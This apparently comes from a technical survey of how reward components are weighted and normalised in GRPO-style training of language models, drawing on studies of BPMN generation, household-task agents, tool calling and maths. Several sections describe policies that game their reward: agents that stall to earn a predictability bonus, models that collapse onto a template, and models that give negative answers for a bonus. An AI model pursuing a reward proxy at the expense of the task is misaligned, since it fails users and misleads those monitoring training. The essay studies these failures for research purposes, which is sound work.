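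This is one person's judgement of three runs whose weights he knew, and he gives no measurement of diversity. It is interesting mainly because he also rated the pool. He preferred judge-led, while the judge meant to reflect his taste gave more wins to hps-led. One reason may be that he judged whole collections, whereas the reward scores each painting separately. No component rewards variety, so a policy that repeats one winning flower can score as high as a policy that finds eight different ones. Judge-led may also have stayed more varied simply because it learned more slowly. After thirty nearly flat steps it had less time to settle on a style, and in its last third it was still producing four times as many paintings below 0.3 as hps-led.

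## Process-model generation: fixed weights that did not buy what they emphasised

The watercolour runs compared weights on two learned scores, with only one run per mix. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) provide a cleaner test in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, because fixed formulas compute every score and two of the rewards are mathematically identical. They trained language models to turn written descriptions of procedures into diagrams in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a standard for flowcharts of work. Tripling the weight on one kind of quality usually failed to improve that quality, and sometimes made it worse.

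### Three scores and six rewards

The policy writes a compact text version of the diagram, which a program translates into BPMN. An output is valid if the translation works and the diagram has at least two elements, such as tasks or events. Each valid diagram gets three scores between 0 and 1:

- Syntactic quality averages 16 rules of the notation. One rule is that every gateway that splits the flow needs a matching gateway that joins it again.
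- Pragmatic quality estimates how easily a person could read the diagram, from 15 measures of complexity such as size and depth of nesting. Simpler diagrams mostly score higher.
- Semantic quality is the diagram's similarity to a reference diagram of the same procedure, averaged over seven measures of labels, structure and order.

The reward for a valid diagram is a weighted sum of these scores. Two of the six rewards weight them equally and give invalid outputs −1. They differ only in their code, which lets the researchers check whether the implementation matters. The third reward keeps the equal weights but gives invalid outputs 0. The other three keep the −1 penalty and weight the scores 3:1:1, each emphasising a different score.

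The training algorithm, GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), samples four rollouts per prompt and calculates advantages as GRPO does, including dividing by the group's standard deviation. Unlike GRPO, it clips changes in the probability of whole outputs instead of single tokens. GSPO does not rescale the components separately, and their shared range of 0 to 1 does not give them equal spread.

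The policies were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Each started either as published or after fine-tuning to copy 1,552 reference diagrams. Rombach and colleagues count 48 configurations, but half only add a grammar constraint when the trained model generates its output, so 24 combinations of model, starting point and reward needed training.

### What the weights bought

These are the average scores of valid outputs for the models that started from fine-tuning, with the number of valid outputs out of 105:

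| Reward | Llama syntactic | Llama pragmatic | Llama semantic | Llama valid | Qwen syntactic | Qwen pragmatic | Qwen semantic | Qwen valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
| Equal, version 1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Equal, version 2 | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 | 0.876 | 0.922 | 0.584 | 101 |
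| Equal, no penalty | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |
| Syntactic 3:1:1 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Pragmatic 3:1:1 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Semantic 3:1:1 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

To compare two models, Rombach and colleagues took the difference between the models' scores on each description for which both produced a valid diagram. They randomly flipped the signs of those differences 99,999 times to see how often chance alone gave an average as large. For the weight comparisons, they applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying each p-value by nine, the number of tests per model.

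For Llama, each emphasis lowered the quality it was meant to raise. Compared with version 1 of the equal weights, syntactic quality fell by 0.264 under syntactic emphasis, pragmatic quality by 0.120 under pragmatic emphasis, and semantic quality by 0.027 under semantic emphasis. All three differences passed the test, although the semantic one is based on at most 38 descriptions.

Qwen responded better to the weights. Emphasising pragmatic quality raised it by 0.023 and semantic quality by 0.022, but lowered syntactic quality by 0.079. Emphasising semantic quality lowered it by 0.019, and emphasising syntactic quality left it unchanged. Rombach and colleagues conclude that every weighted reward improved Qwen's pragmatic quality and reduced its syntactic quality, whichever score it emphasised. Pragmatic quality did rise in all three runs, by 0.008 to 0.038, but syntactic quality fell in only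 two of them.

Two runs also collapsed into producing similar outputs whatever the description. With syntactic emphasis, Llama's syntactic scores clustered tightly around 0.662. Qwen collapsed with equal weights and no penalty, so uneven weights are not necessary for a collapse. It settled on one small template that satisfied about 12 of the 16 rules, and its syntactic scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002 across all the descriptions.

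Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default, but their results support this only for models that start from fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, Llama scored higher on all three measures with semantic emphasis than with version 1 of the equal weights (0.867, 0.935 and 0.588, against 0.664, 0.885 and 0.546). Qwen scored slightly higher on the emphasised quality with two of the rewards, reaching 0.898 instead of 0.875 for syntactic quality and 0.938 instead of 0.920 for pragmatic quality. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

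### Identical rewards, different models

The permutation test can show that two trained models differ, but not that their reward weights caused the difference. For example, the two equal-weight versions trained from fine-tuned Llama differed by 0.059 in syntactic quality, which was highly significant under the test. Without fine-tuning, they averaged 0.839 and 0.664. A difference of 0.05 between two Llama runs may therefore have nothing to do with the weights.

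The lower-scoring of those two runs also nearly matches the collapsed one. It scored 0.664, 0.885 and 0.546 under equal weights, while the run with syntactic emphasis scored 0.662, 0.884 and 0.551. The two runs started from different points and used different weights, yet they seem to have produced much the same kind of diagram.

Chance probably doesn't explain all of the difference, though. Among the six Llama runs that started from fine-tuning, the three with equal weights all had at least 99 valid outputs and pragmatic quality of at least 0.923. The three with uneven weights had at most 82 valid outputs and pragmatic quality of at most 0.884. If the weights made no difference, all three uneven runs would rank below the equal-weight runs only one time in twenty. This is suggestive, but the two groups overlap among the runs without fine-tuning.

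### Testing the explanations

It helps to score the equal-weight model by the other runs' rewards. Under the weights that emphasise syntactic quality, version 1 of the equal-weight Llama model gets

$$0.6 \times 0.926 + 0.2 \times 0.934 + 0.2 \times 0.594 = 0.861$$

The model trained with those weights scores only 0.684. It failed to find diagrams that scored higher on its own reward, rather than trading other qualities for syntactic quality as intended. Llama's other two emphasised runs and Qwen with semantic emphasis failed in the same way. Only Qwen with pragmatic emphasis traded one quality for another and came out ahead on its own reward, by just 0.848 to 0.845.

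The collapsed Llama run still improved its total reward because it learned to produce valid diagrams, so a rising reward curve could easily have hidden the loss of quality. With each invalid output counted as −1, the average reward on the 105 test descriptions rose from about −0.39 after fine-tuning to 0.32. Over the same training, the weighted quality of the valid outputs fell from 0.765 to 0.684, although the later average includes descriptions on which the earlier model had failed.

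Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure of uneven weights. One is that a 3:1:1 reward makes the ranking of rollouts depend on a single score, and that a fine-tuned model's outputs vary too little on that score to give a stable signal. The two parts of this explanation don't fit together well. If the three scores had equal spreads and were uncorrelated, the emphasised score would have an effective weight of 82 percent. If its spread were only a third of the others', its effective weight would be 33 percent, and the other two scores would mostly determine the ranking.

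Unequal spread can therefore weaken an emphasis, but it can't reverse one at the start of training. For any fixed set of rollouts, raising a component's weight makes the total track that component more closely. Both runs began from the same fine-tuned model, so the first updates with syntactic emphasis must have favoured syntactic quality at least as consistently as the first updates with equal weights.

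Spread is better at explaining why a collapse lasts. Once nearly every rollout has a syntactic score of 0.662, low-variance components can dominate, as in the tied groups described earlier. Rombach and colleagues don't report spreads within groups, so it is unclear how often this happened.

Their other explanation is that all three scores depend on the same diagram, so pursuing one disrupts the structure that the others rely on. Whether that happens depends on the sign of the correlations between the scores. If good syntax usually came with good scores on the other two, emphasising it should have helped them too. If more detailed diagrams have better semantic quality but are harder to read, emphasising one of these qualities should lower the other. Qwen's run with pragmatic emphasis looks like such a trade-off, but Llama's emphasised runs had losses without any gains.

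A third possibility is that pragmatic quality is the easiest score to raise. Rombach and colleagues observe that a policy can always make its diagrams simpler, without learning the notation's rules or knowing the reference diagram. All twelve runs that started from fine-tuning ended with higher pragmatic quality than the fine-tuned model, even those that gave it a weight of one fifth. Semantic quality never rose by more than 0.033, even with a weight of three fifths. This possibility fits Qwen's results well, but not Llama's, because Llama had its lowest pragmatic score when the reward emphasised that score. Unstable training seems the more likely cause for Llama.

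A few measurements would help separate these explanations. Scoring one saved set of rollouts from the fine-tuned model under every reward would show the initial spreads and correlations, and how often the weights change the ranking. This would require no more training. Recording the spreads and the size of the diagrams during training would test the other explanations. If simplifying the diagrams is an easy way to raise the reward, they should shrink early under every reward. If lost spread causes the problem, the spread of the syntactic score should disappear before the score stalls. Several runs with each reward would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

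### Two other tests of fixed weights

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) also found in *SOTOPIA-RL* that equal weights worked best. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for role-played conversations in which each speaker has a private goal. GPT-4o rated how much each utterance contributed to the speaker's goal, to the relationship and to gaining knowledge. The researchers rescaled each rating to between 0 and 1, averaged the three and trained a reward model to predict the average. GRPO therefore received a single score, and the weights affected that score only through the reward model's training data.

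On the harder of two benchmarks, equal weights gave a goal score of 7.81 out of 10. Doubling the weight on knowledge gave 7.41, on the relationship 7.27, and on the goal itself 7.05, the lowest of the four. The paper's main text says that the weights have little impact, but its appendix says that reweighting "consistently hurts performance", which matches these scores.

The results don't follow a smooth pattern, however. Training on the goal rating alone gave 7.21. Doubling the goal's weight, which makes it half of the total, gave a result below both 7.21 and 7.81, although one would expect it to fall between them. It seems more likely that the reward models differed in quality, or that training runs vary by several tenths of a point, than that half is a uniquely bad share. Yu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs that could settle this.

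Changing the weights made almost no difference in *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025), but the method doesn't train a policy. It improves one image at a time by following the gradient of four reward models to adjust the random noise from which an image generator starts. In one experiment, the researchers replaced equal weights with weights proportional to each reward's correlation with human ratings, calculated separately for each category of prompt. The average benchmark score changed from 0.5542 to 0.5595 on one generator, from 0.5554 to 0.5539 on another, and from 0.5560 to 0.5582 on the third.

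In some categories the new weights were almost the same as the old ones. For prompts about numbers of objects, the four correlations were between 0.462 and 0.484, which gave weights between 0.98 and 1.02. For colour, the weights ranged from 0.39 to 1.37, but the scores still changed by less than 0.01 for every generator.

CARINOX also limits each reward's gradient to a length of 0.01 before applying the weights. The gradients' average lengths ranged from 0.16 to 39 at the steps that Kasaei and colleagues report, so most were probably cut to the same length. This removes the differences in scale that can make nominal weights misleading. If the weights were applied before the limit, the limit would remove most of their effect. The experiment suggests that moderate changes in weight matter little once the rewards' gradients are equally long, at least when each image is optimised separately.

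### What a linear sum can select

Llama with syntactic emphasis was worse than the equal-weight model on all three scores. Rombach and colleagues compare their results with work in which simple weighted sums lead to solutions that are worse than others on every objective. But when all the weights are positive, the option with the highest sum can't be worse than another on every component, because the other would then have a higher sum. The fault therefore lay in the training, not in the use of a sum.

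The real limit concerns balanced options. Suppose that a policy can produce three diagrams of the same procedure:

| Diagram | Pragmatic | Semantic | Sum at 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum at 0.6 and 0.4 | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.770 | 0.50 |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| Detailed | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.680 | 0.50 |

No other diagram beats the balanced one on both scores, so it lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't improve on one score without losing on another. But no weights select it. If the weights add up to one, its weighted sum is always 0.70, while the better of the other two always reaches at least 0.725. On a plot of the two scores, the balanced diagram lies in a dent in the frontier, below the straight line joining the other two. If it scored 0.75 on both, it would lie above that line,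 and any pragmatic weight between about 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

*In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this inability to reach concave parts of the frontier as a limitation of its own method. But *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that linear weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may choose at random. Both are right, because random choice removes the concave parts. A policy that produces the concise diagram half the time and the detailed one the other half averages 0.725 on both scores, which beats the balanced diagram. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this holds in general because the average scores such policies can achieve form a convex set.

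Language models choose outputs at random, so they lose nothing on average scores. But a user who asks for one diagram still gets either one that leaves out too much or one that is hard to read. *gTLO* (2022) draws a corresponding distinction between applying a utility function to a policy's average scores and averaging the utility of individual outcomes. The two are the same for a weighted sum, but a developer who wants every output to be balanced needs the second, with a nonlinear utility function.

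The even mixture is also fragile. At equal weights, the concise and detailed diagrams tie. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the concise diagram totals 0.7295 and the detailed one 0.7205. Training with GSPO or GRPO would magnify that gap and push the policy towards producing only concise diagrams. A small change in the weights would therefore switch the policy between all concise and all detailed diagrams instead of slightly adjusting the balance.

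A concave utility function can favour balance because it gives less credit for further gains in a score that is already high. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such functions can express fairness or risk aversion, but that their gradients are harder to estimate. If the function applies to average scores, training has to estimate those averages from samples, and putting a noisy estimate through a curved function introduces bias. Applying the function to each output separately avoids this problem. For example, rewarding each diagram by the lower of its two scores would select the balanced one, but the policy would get no credit for improving the higher score.

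## Household-task agents: a small bonus takes over when the main reward is tied

In the worked example with four tied rollouts, a length term with a coefficient of 0.05 determined the whole update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows the damage this can do over a full training run. Wang gave language-model agents a bonus of at most 1 percent of the reward for success. The 4-billion-parameter agents trained with the bonus ended up solving almost none of their tasks, while those trained without it solved about 44 percent.

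### A bonus for predicting what comes next

The agents worked in ALFWorld, a suite of text-based household tasks. *ALFWorld* (2020) created it by converting scenes from a household simulator into text games, in which a single command such as "heat" or "clean" replaces several physical movements. The agent reads a description of what it can see, writes a command and reads the result, for up to 50 steps. Each rollout is a whole episode, with a reward of 10 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails, minus 0.1 for each invalid command.

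An agent that rarely succeeds learns little from a reward that comes only at the end, so developers often add rewards for individual steps. Wang's agents had to predict three features of the next observation along with each command: their location, whether any objects would be visible, and the state of the receptacle, such as a cupboard. A program compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The bonus at step t was

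$$\lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

The intermediate scores cancel over an episode, leaving 0.1 times the difference between the last score and the first. The bonus therefore can't change an episode's total by more than 0.1.

These features are easiest to predict when nothing changes. An agent that keeps repeating a command with no effect can predict them correctly every time by copying its previous observation. The paper's title refers to the old puzzle of why a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise wouldn't go into a dark room and stay there.

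This bonus rewards inactivity, even though an agent whose score stays at 1 earns a difference of 0 at every step, because the trainer treats each step as a separate sample. By the time the agent acts at step t, $\Phi_{t-1}$ is fixed, so the only way to increase that step's bonus is to increase $\Phi_t$. The subtraction of $\Phi_t$ one step later counts against the next sample. Because the prediction and the command belong to the same output, the update reinforces commands with predictable results as well as accurate predictions.

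Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for 150 updates each. By the end, all three predicted perfectly but ran to the 50-step limit without succeeding. Their success rates first reached zero at updates 30, 85 and 65, respectively. When Wang replayed the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter policy, it visited 1.25 locations per episode and repeated its previous command 93 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 locations and 21 percent for a healthy policy of the same size. Only 0.5 percent of its commands were invalid, compared with 17.3 percent for the healthy policy, so anyone monitoring only that rate would have thought it was behaving well.

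### When the coefficient matters and when it cancels

Leave out the penalty for now, and write a rollout's reward as $T_i + \lambda s_i$, where $T_i$ is the task reward and $s_i$ is the bonus before multiplication by λ. With the usual safety constant ε in the denominator, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(T_i - \bar T) + \lambda (s_i - \bar s)}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where bars denote group averages and σ is the standard deviation of the total.

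When some of the four rollouts in one of Wang's groups succeed and others fail, the task reward has a standard deviation of at least 4.33 within that group. At λ = 0.1, the bonus can then change an advantage by only about 0.035, and halving λ roughly halves that change, as expected.

If all four fail, $T_i - \bar T$ is zero for every rollout and only the bonus is left, both above and below the line:

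$$A_i = \frac{\lambda (s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda \sigma_s + \epsilon} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s + \epsilon/\lambda}$$

Here $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of $s$. The coefficient λ appears only in the term ε/λ. With ε at 0.000001, as in Wang's trainer, this term is 0.00001 at λ = 0.1 and 0.0001 at λ = 0.01, which is negligible unless the predictions are nearly identical. The coefficient cancels in the same way if all four rollouts succeed. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive both regimes for a different bonus, which they add to a reward for agreeing with the majority answer.

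Groups without a success are common early in training. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, independently of the others, 66 percent of groups of four contain no success. Wang estimates that about 65 percent of groups had no success early in the original collapsing run, and that this share later rose to over 90 percent. In healthy runs it fell to about 25 percent.

As more groups fail completely, the bonus's share of the update grows. This makes the agent more predictable and less likely to succeed, so still more groups fail. Wang logged this share directly in two further runs with groups of 8 and 16. In both, it reached 100 percent as success fell to zero, after which the task reward no longer contributed to the update.

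### Why the advantages were so large

Wang's trainer uses the sample standard deviation, so no advantage in a group of four rollouts can exceed 1.5 in absolute value. Yet Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in groups where every rollout failed.

The trainer calculates the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group, not over its four episode totals, so four episodes of 50 steps give a pool of 200 values. The largest possible advantage in a pool of n values is $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, or about 14 for 200.

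For example, suppose that all four episodes fail and contain no invalid commands. The prediction score stays the same on 196 steps, rises from 0 to 1 on two, and falls from 1 to 0 on two. The bonuses are 0, λ and −λ, with a standard deviation of about 0.14λ. Whatever the value of λ, the two steps where the score rises get advantages of about +7, and the two where it falls get about −7. The advantages would be smaller if the score changed on more steps, so a nearly perfect predictor gets an especially large penalty for a single mistake.

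Pooling also makes the cap on the episode total ineffective. If the score rises once and falls once during an episode, the total bonus is zero, but two of the steps have advantages with a magnitude of about 7. A developer who checked only the total return would wrongly conclude that the bonus was negligible.

### Lowering the coefficient

Wang registered in advance the prediction that changing λ would make no difference, and then trained the 4-billion-parameter model at three values. The success rates are averages over the last six checks during training:

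| λ | Size of advantages in all-fail groups | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | 9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.0% |

The matching run without a bonus averaged 49.5 percent. This supports the derivation, but the penalty for invalid commands complicates the evidence because it also varies among failed steps. Four invalid commands in a pool of 200 otherwise identical steps would each get an advantage of about −7, so the size of an advantage doesn't show whether it came from the bonus or the penalty.

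The penalty for invalid commands could also have made the coefficient matter for a while. If 17.3 percent of commands are invalid, the penalty has a spread of 0.038. A bonus with λ = 0.01 has a spread of at most 0.01, so if the two are uncorrelated, it accounts for no more than 7 percent of their combined variance. But invalid commands become rarer as the agent learns. At a rate of 0.5 percent, over a third of pools of 200 steps would contain none, and the bonus would control those pools whatever its coefficient. A lower coefficient might therefore delay the takeover without preventing it. Wang accepts that the three runs can't separate the two influences and relies on the runs without a bonus, which had the same penalty and the same division but never collapsed.

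Phasing out the bonus worked only when Wang did it early. With a slow schedule, the success rate began to fall when the bonus weight λ had dropped to about 0.068, and it didn't recover even after λ was nearly zero. With a faster schedule that removed the bonus before this decline, the final success rate was 40.1 percent.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a deliberately bad bonus that rewarded a model for answering mathematics problems with negative numbers. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made almost all answers negative and reduced accuracy to 2 to 3 percent, compared with 31 percent without the bonus. Smaller weights only delayed the collapse. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a weight of 0.1 did not collapse, possibly because a stronger model produces fewer groups with no correct answer. Lowering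 a bonus's weight can therefore help, but it does not reliably prevent collapse.

### Removing one cause at a time

Wang's explanation requires the bonus, the division by the group's standard deviation, and groups in which every attempt fails. Removing any one of them should prevent the collapse. Wang tested all three, along with several other ways of using the predictions. These are the success rates of the final 4-billion-parameter policies on 140 games:

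| Training setup | Success rate, one figure per run |
|---|---|
| No bonus, with division | 42.9%, 40.7%, 48.6% |
| Bonus, with division | 0.7%, 0.0% |
| Bonus, without division | 52.9% |
| No bonus, without division | 57.9% |
| Bonus, with division, all-fail groups dropped | 40.7% |
| Bonus normalised separately, capped at λ | 27.9%, 32.1% |
| Separate loss on correct predictions | 68.6%, 57.9%, 52.1% |
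| Separate loss on shuffled predictions | 81.4%, 67.9% |
| Separate loss on random words in the same format | 87.1% |

The margin of error is about ±8 points for most rows, not counting differences between training runs. With that margin, the collapse is unmistakable, but most of the smaller differences are uncertain. Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the bonus still didn't help, since the run with neither division nor bonus did at least as well.

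Results from other algorithms suggest that dividing by a group's standard deviation causes the collapse. GiGPO, which adds comparisons between individual steps but still divides this way, also collapsed. PPO, which has no groups, and RLOO, which compares rollouts within a group without dividing, did not collapse. Neither did REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A batch usually contains some successes, so its standard deviation stays large even when one group ties. Wang ran each of these algorithms only once with the bonus.

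A random bonus with the same variance separates the effect of amplification from the effect of a bad incentive. It reduced success to 23.4 percent, about half the rate without a bonus, but the policy never became stuck at zero. The loss is expected, because *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise when rewards vary little. Its lower bound on the squared error of the gradient quadruples when the standard deviation halves. A complete collapse apparently also requires that the agent have a way to increase the bonus at the expense of the task.

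In the last three rows of the table, the predictions are no longer part of the reward. A separate loss trained the model to reproduce the correct prediction text, while GRPO continued to use the task reward and the penalty. The three runs averaged 59.5 percent, compared with 44.1 percent for the ordinary runs. Predictions shuffled between steps worked at least as well, and so did random words, so the gain doesn't show that learning to predict the world helps an agent act in it. Wang attributes the gain to a regularising effect of the extra training, not to the content of the predictions.

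This loss never passes through the group's normalisation, so its coefficient can't cancel in the same way, but training can still fail. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of the three runs on correct predictions fell to zero success, while the third reached 85 percent. One of the failed runs reached about 65 percent when repeated with half the loss weight. A single repeat can't prove that the weight caused the failure, but the result is what we would expect if the coefficient still has an effect.

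### What each remedy costs

Dropping the division is the simplest remedy, and Wang's experiments support it. In an all-fail group the bonus then contributes advantages of about 0.1 instead of 7, and a smaller λ reduces them further. The change probably does little harm in ordinary training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics and removed both the division and the adjustment for answer length. Accuracy was 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two runs, compared with 52.6 percent for one standard run. However, dropping the division also removes the extra weight on prompts that the policy rarely solves, and that weight helped in Bay and Yearick's simulations.

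The division has to be switched off from the start. When Wang switched it off in a run that had already collapsed, there was no success in another 50 updates. Switching it off also works only if the bonus is small compared with the task reward. Wang's reward for success was a hundred times λ. When Li and colleagues gave correct answers and negative answers equal weight, models trained without the division still gave negative answers almost every time.

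A larger constant ε in the denominator would shrink the advantages where only the bonus varies, but barely change them where the task reward varies. With ε = 0.1, the advantages of about 7 in the pool of 200 steps described above would fall to 0.88 at λ = 0.1 and to 0.10 at λ = 0.01, so the coefficient would again affect their size. A group with one success in four has a standard deviation of 4.33, so its advantages would shrink by only 2 percent. Wang kept the default constant, so these figures are calculations rather than experimental results.

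The constant shrinks small differences in reward whether or not they are important. If task scores range continuously from 0 to 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.05 within a group, an ε of 0.1 would cut their advantages to a third of normal size. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps, describes this as a weak-signal regime and finds that groups with very little spread tend to become more common during training. A constant that is harmless at first could therefore suppress much of the useful signal later.

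Dropping groups in which every attempt fails prevents the bonus from taking over. In Wang's run, this discarded between 23 and 77 percent of the samples at each update, all of which had already taken computing time to produce. The agent succeeded in 40.7 percent of the 140 games, close to the 42.9 percent in the matching run without a bonus, but its success rate was about 10 points lower than that run's in the checks during training.

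The filter must test the task reward alone. Bay and Yearick explain that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops groups whose rewards have no spread. If it applied that test to the total reward, almost any bonus would create spread and keep the tied groups in the batch. Even a filter on the task reward misses near-ties. Wang repeated the experiment in WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores purchases continuously from 0 to 1, so groups rarely tie exactly. The bonus still reduced success from 60 percent to 0.5 percent on the smaller version of the shop, and removing the division restored it to 57.5 percent.

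Giving the bonus only after success goes further, because a failed rollout can't earn it. Li and colleagues gave wrong outputs 0, correct ones 0.5, and correct ones that also earned the bonus 1. With a bonus for negative answers, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 63.2 percent of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 63.4 percent with the correctness reward alone. In a programming test with a bonus for speed, the same model solved as many problems as it did with the correctness reward alone, and its programs ran about 11 percent faster. A bonus for short answers in mathematics lowered scores by 3 to 5 points.

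Success must still earn some reward without the bonus. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding only answers that were both correct and negative. The larger model collapsed, and the smaller one stalled at 38.7 percent, because only about 5 percent of the problems had a negative answer.

A bonus given after success also keeps its full influence when every rollout succeeds. Gwak and Ritter gave theirs only to answers that agreed with the majority, so it determined the whole update whenever all eight answers agreed, even if they were all wrong. Even so, their model's average score on four benchmarks rose about 2 points more than with the majority reward alone. They trained on each of 30 problems only twice, probably too little for a slow collapse like Wang's to appear.

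The larger drawback, for an agent like Wang's, is that the bonus disappears when the agent most needs guidance. Developers add rewards for individual steps because the agent seldom completes the task, and a bonus that requires completion gives it nothing to learn from until then. Requiring completion is much better suited to preferences among successful outputs, such as faster code, than to teaching an agent how to succeed.

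## Tool calling and mathematics: normalising each reward separately

Wang's bonus took over partly because the trainer summed the rewards before normalising the total. Normalising each reward first gives every component the same spread before the weights apply. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed this method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, as a general replacement for GRPO when a reward has several components. GDPO usually did better than GRPO in their experiments, but it also changes what a weight means, which can be a drawback.

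### Normalise, add, normalise again

GDPO first normalises each component k within its group:

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

It then applies the weights and adds the results:

$$S_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$$

Finally, it normalises these sums across the batch, which contains many groups:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{S_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S$ over every rollout in the batch. The normalised scores already average zero in each group, so $\mu_B$ is zero and the last step only divides by $\sigma_B$. This division stops advantages from growing as developers add components, and without it some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn symbolic music into programs, also adds the usual small constant to $\sigma_k$, so that a component contributes zero when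 every rollout in the group scores the same on it.

Take two rollouts and two pass-or-fail components with equal weights:

| Rollout 1 passes | Rollout 2 passes | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | one | 0 and 1 | −0.707, +0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 |
| neither | both | 0 and 2 | −0.707, +0.707 | −1.414, +1.414 |
| one | that one and the other | 1 and 2 | −0.707, +0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 |
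| one | only the other | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation; dividing by G instead of G − 1 would change 0.707 and 1.414 to 1 and 2. When the other rollout in the group meets no goals, GRPO gives a rollout the same advantage whether it meets one goal or two. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for meeting two, and the batch step preserves that ratio.

Leaving out GRPO's division would also separate these two cases, at ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues object that with more rollouts or components, this produces only slightly more distinct advantages than GRPO, whereas GDPO produces many more. But the number of distinct values is a weak measure of quality, since adding random noise to the rewards would increase it too. In one example, they also incorrectly claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages when two of three rollouts pass only the first test and the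 third passes only the second, so that every total is 1. The normalised scores are 0.577, 0.577 and −1.155 on the first test and the opposite on the second, so with equal weights they cancel.

GDPO distinguishes rare successes from common ones. Suppose that one of four rollouts passes only the first test, two pass only the second, and the last passes neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO gives 0.73 to the rollout that passed the first test and 0.42 to each of the two that passed the second, if the standard deviation is computed by dividing by G, the number of rollouts. For a component with pass rate p, the normalised rewards for passing and failing differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 when half the rollouts pass and 4.1 when one in sixteen does. The larger gap is helpful if few rollouts pass because the test is hard, and harmful if they pass by luck.

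### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call external functions, using four rollouts per prompt for 100 steps. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and compares the function names, parameter names and parameter values with a reference. The format reward is 1 if the output has all the required fields in order and 0 otherwise. These are averages of five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use:

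| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | none | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO changes the balance between the two rewards as well as how they are normalised. If half the rollouts got the lowest score on each reward and half got the highest, correctness would have a spread of 3 and format a spread of 0.5. If the two rewards were also uncorrelated, format's effective weight would be 2.7 percent under GRPO and 50 percent under GDPO. Running GRPO with a coefficient of about 6 on the format reward would show how much of GDPO's gain comes from this shift. The shift alone doesn't obviously explain the results, because accuracy also improved, even though correctness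 lost influence.

The 0 percent is harder to explain. Without the division, the correctness reward rose about as high during training as under GDPO, but none of the five runs learned the format. The division doesn't change the components' shares within a group, so the cause is probably the relative size of updates in different groups. With the division, format gets a full-strength update whenever all four rollouts tie on correctness. Without it, a format advantage is at most 0.75 in size, while a correctness advantage in another group can reach 4.5. The effect that ruined Wang's agents may have been useful here, because the developers wanted the model to learn the low-variance component. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training and don't test whether differences between groups caused it.

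### Mathematics under a length limit

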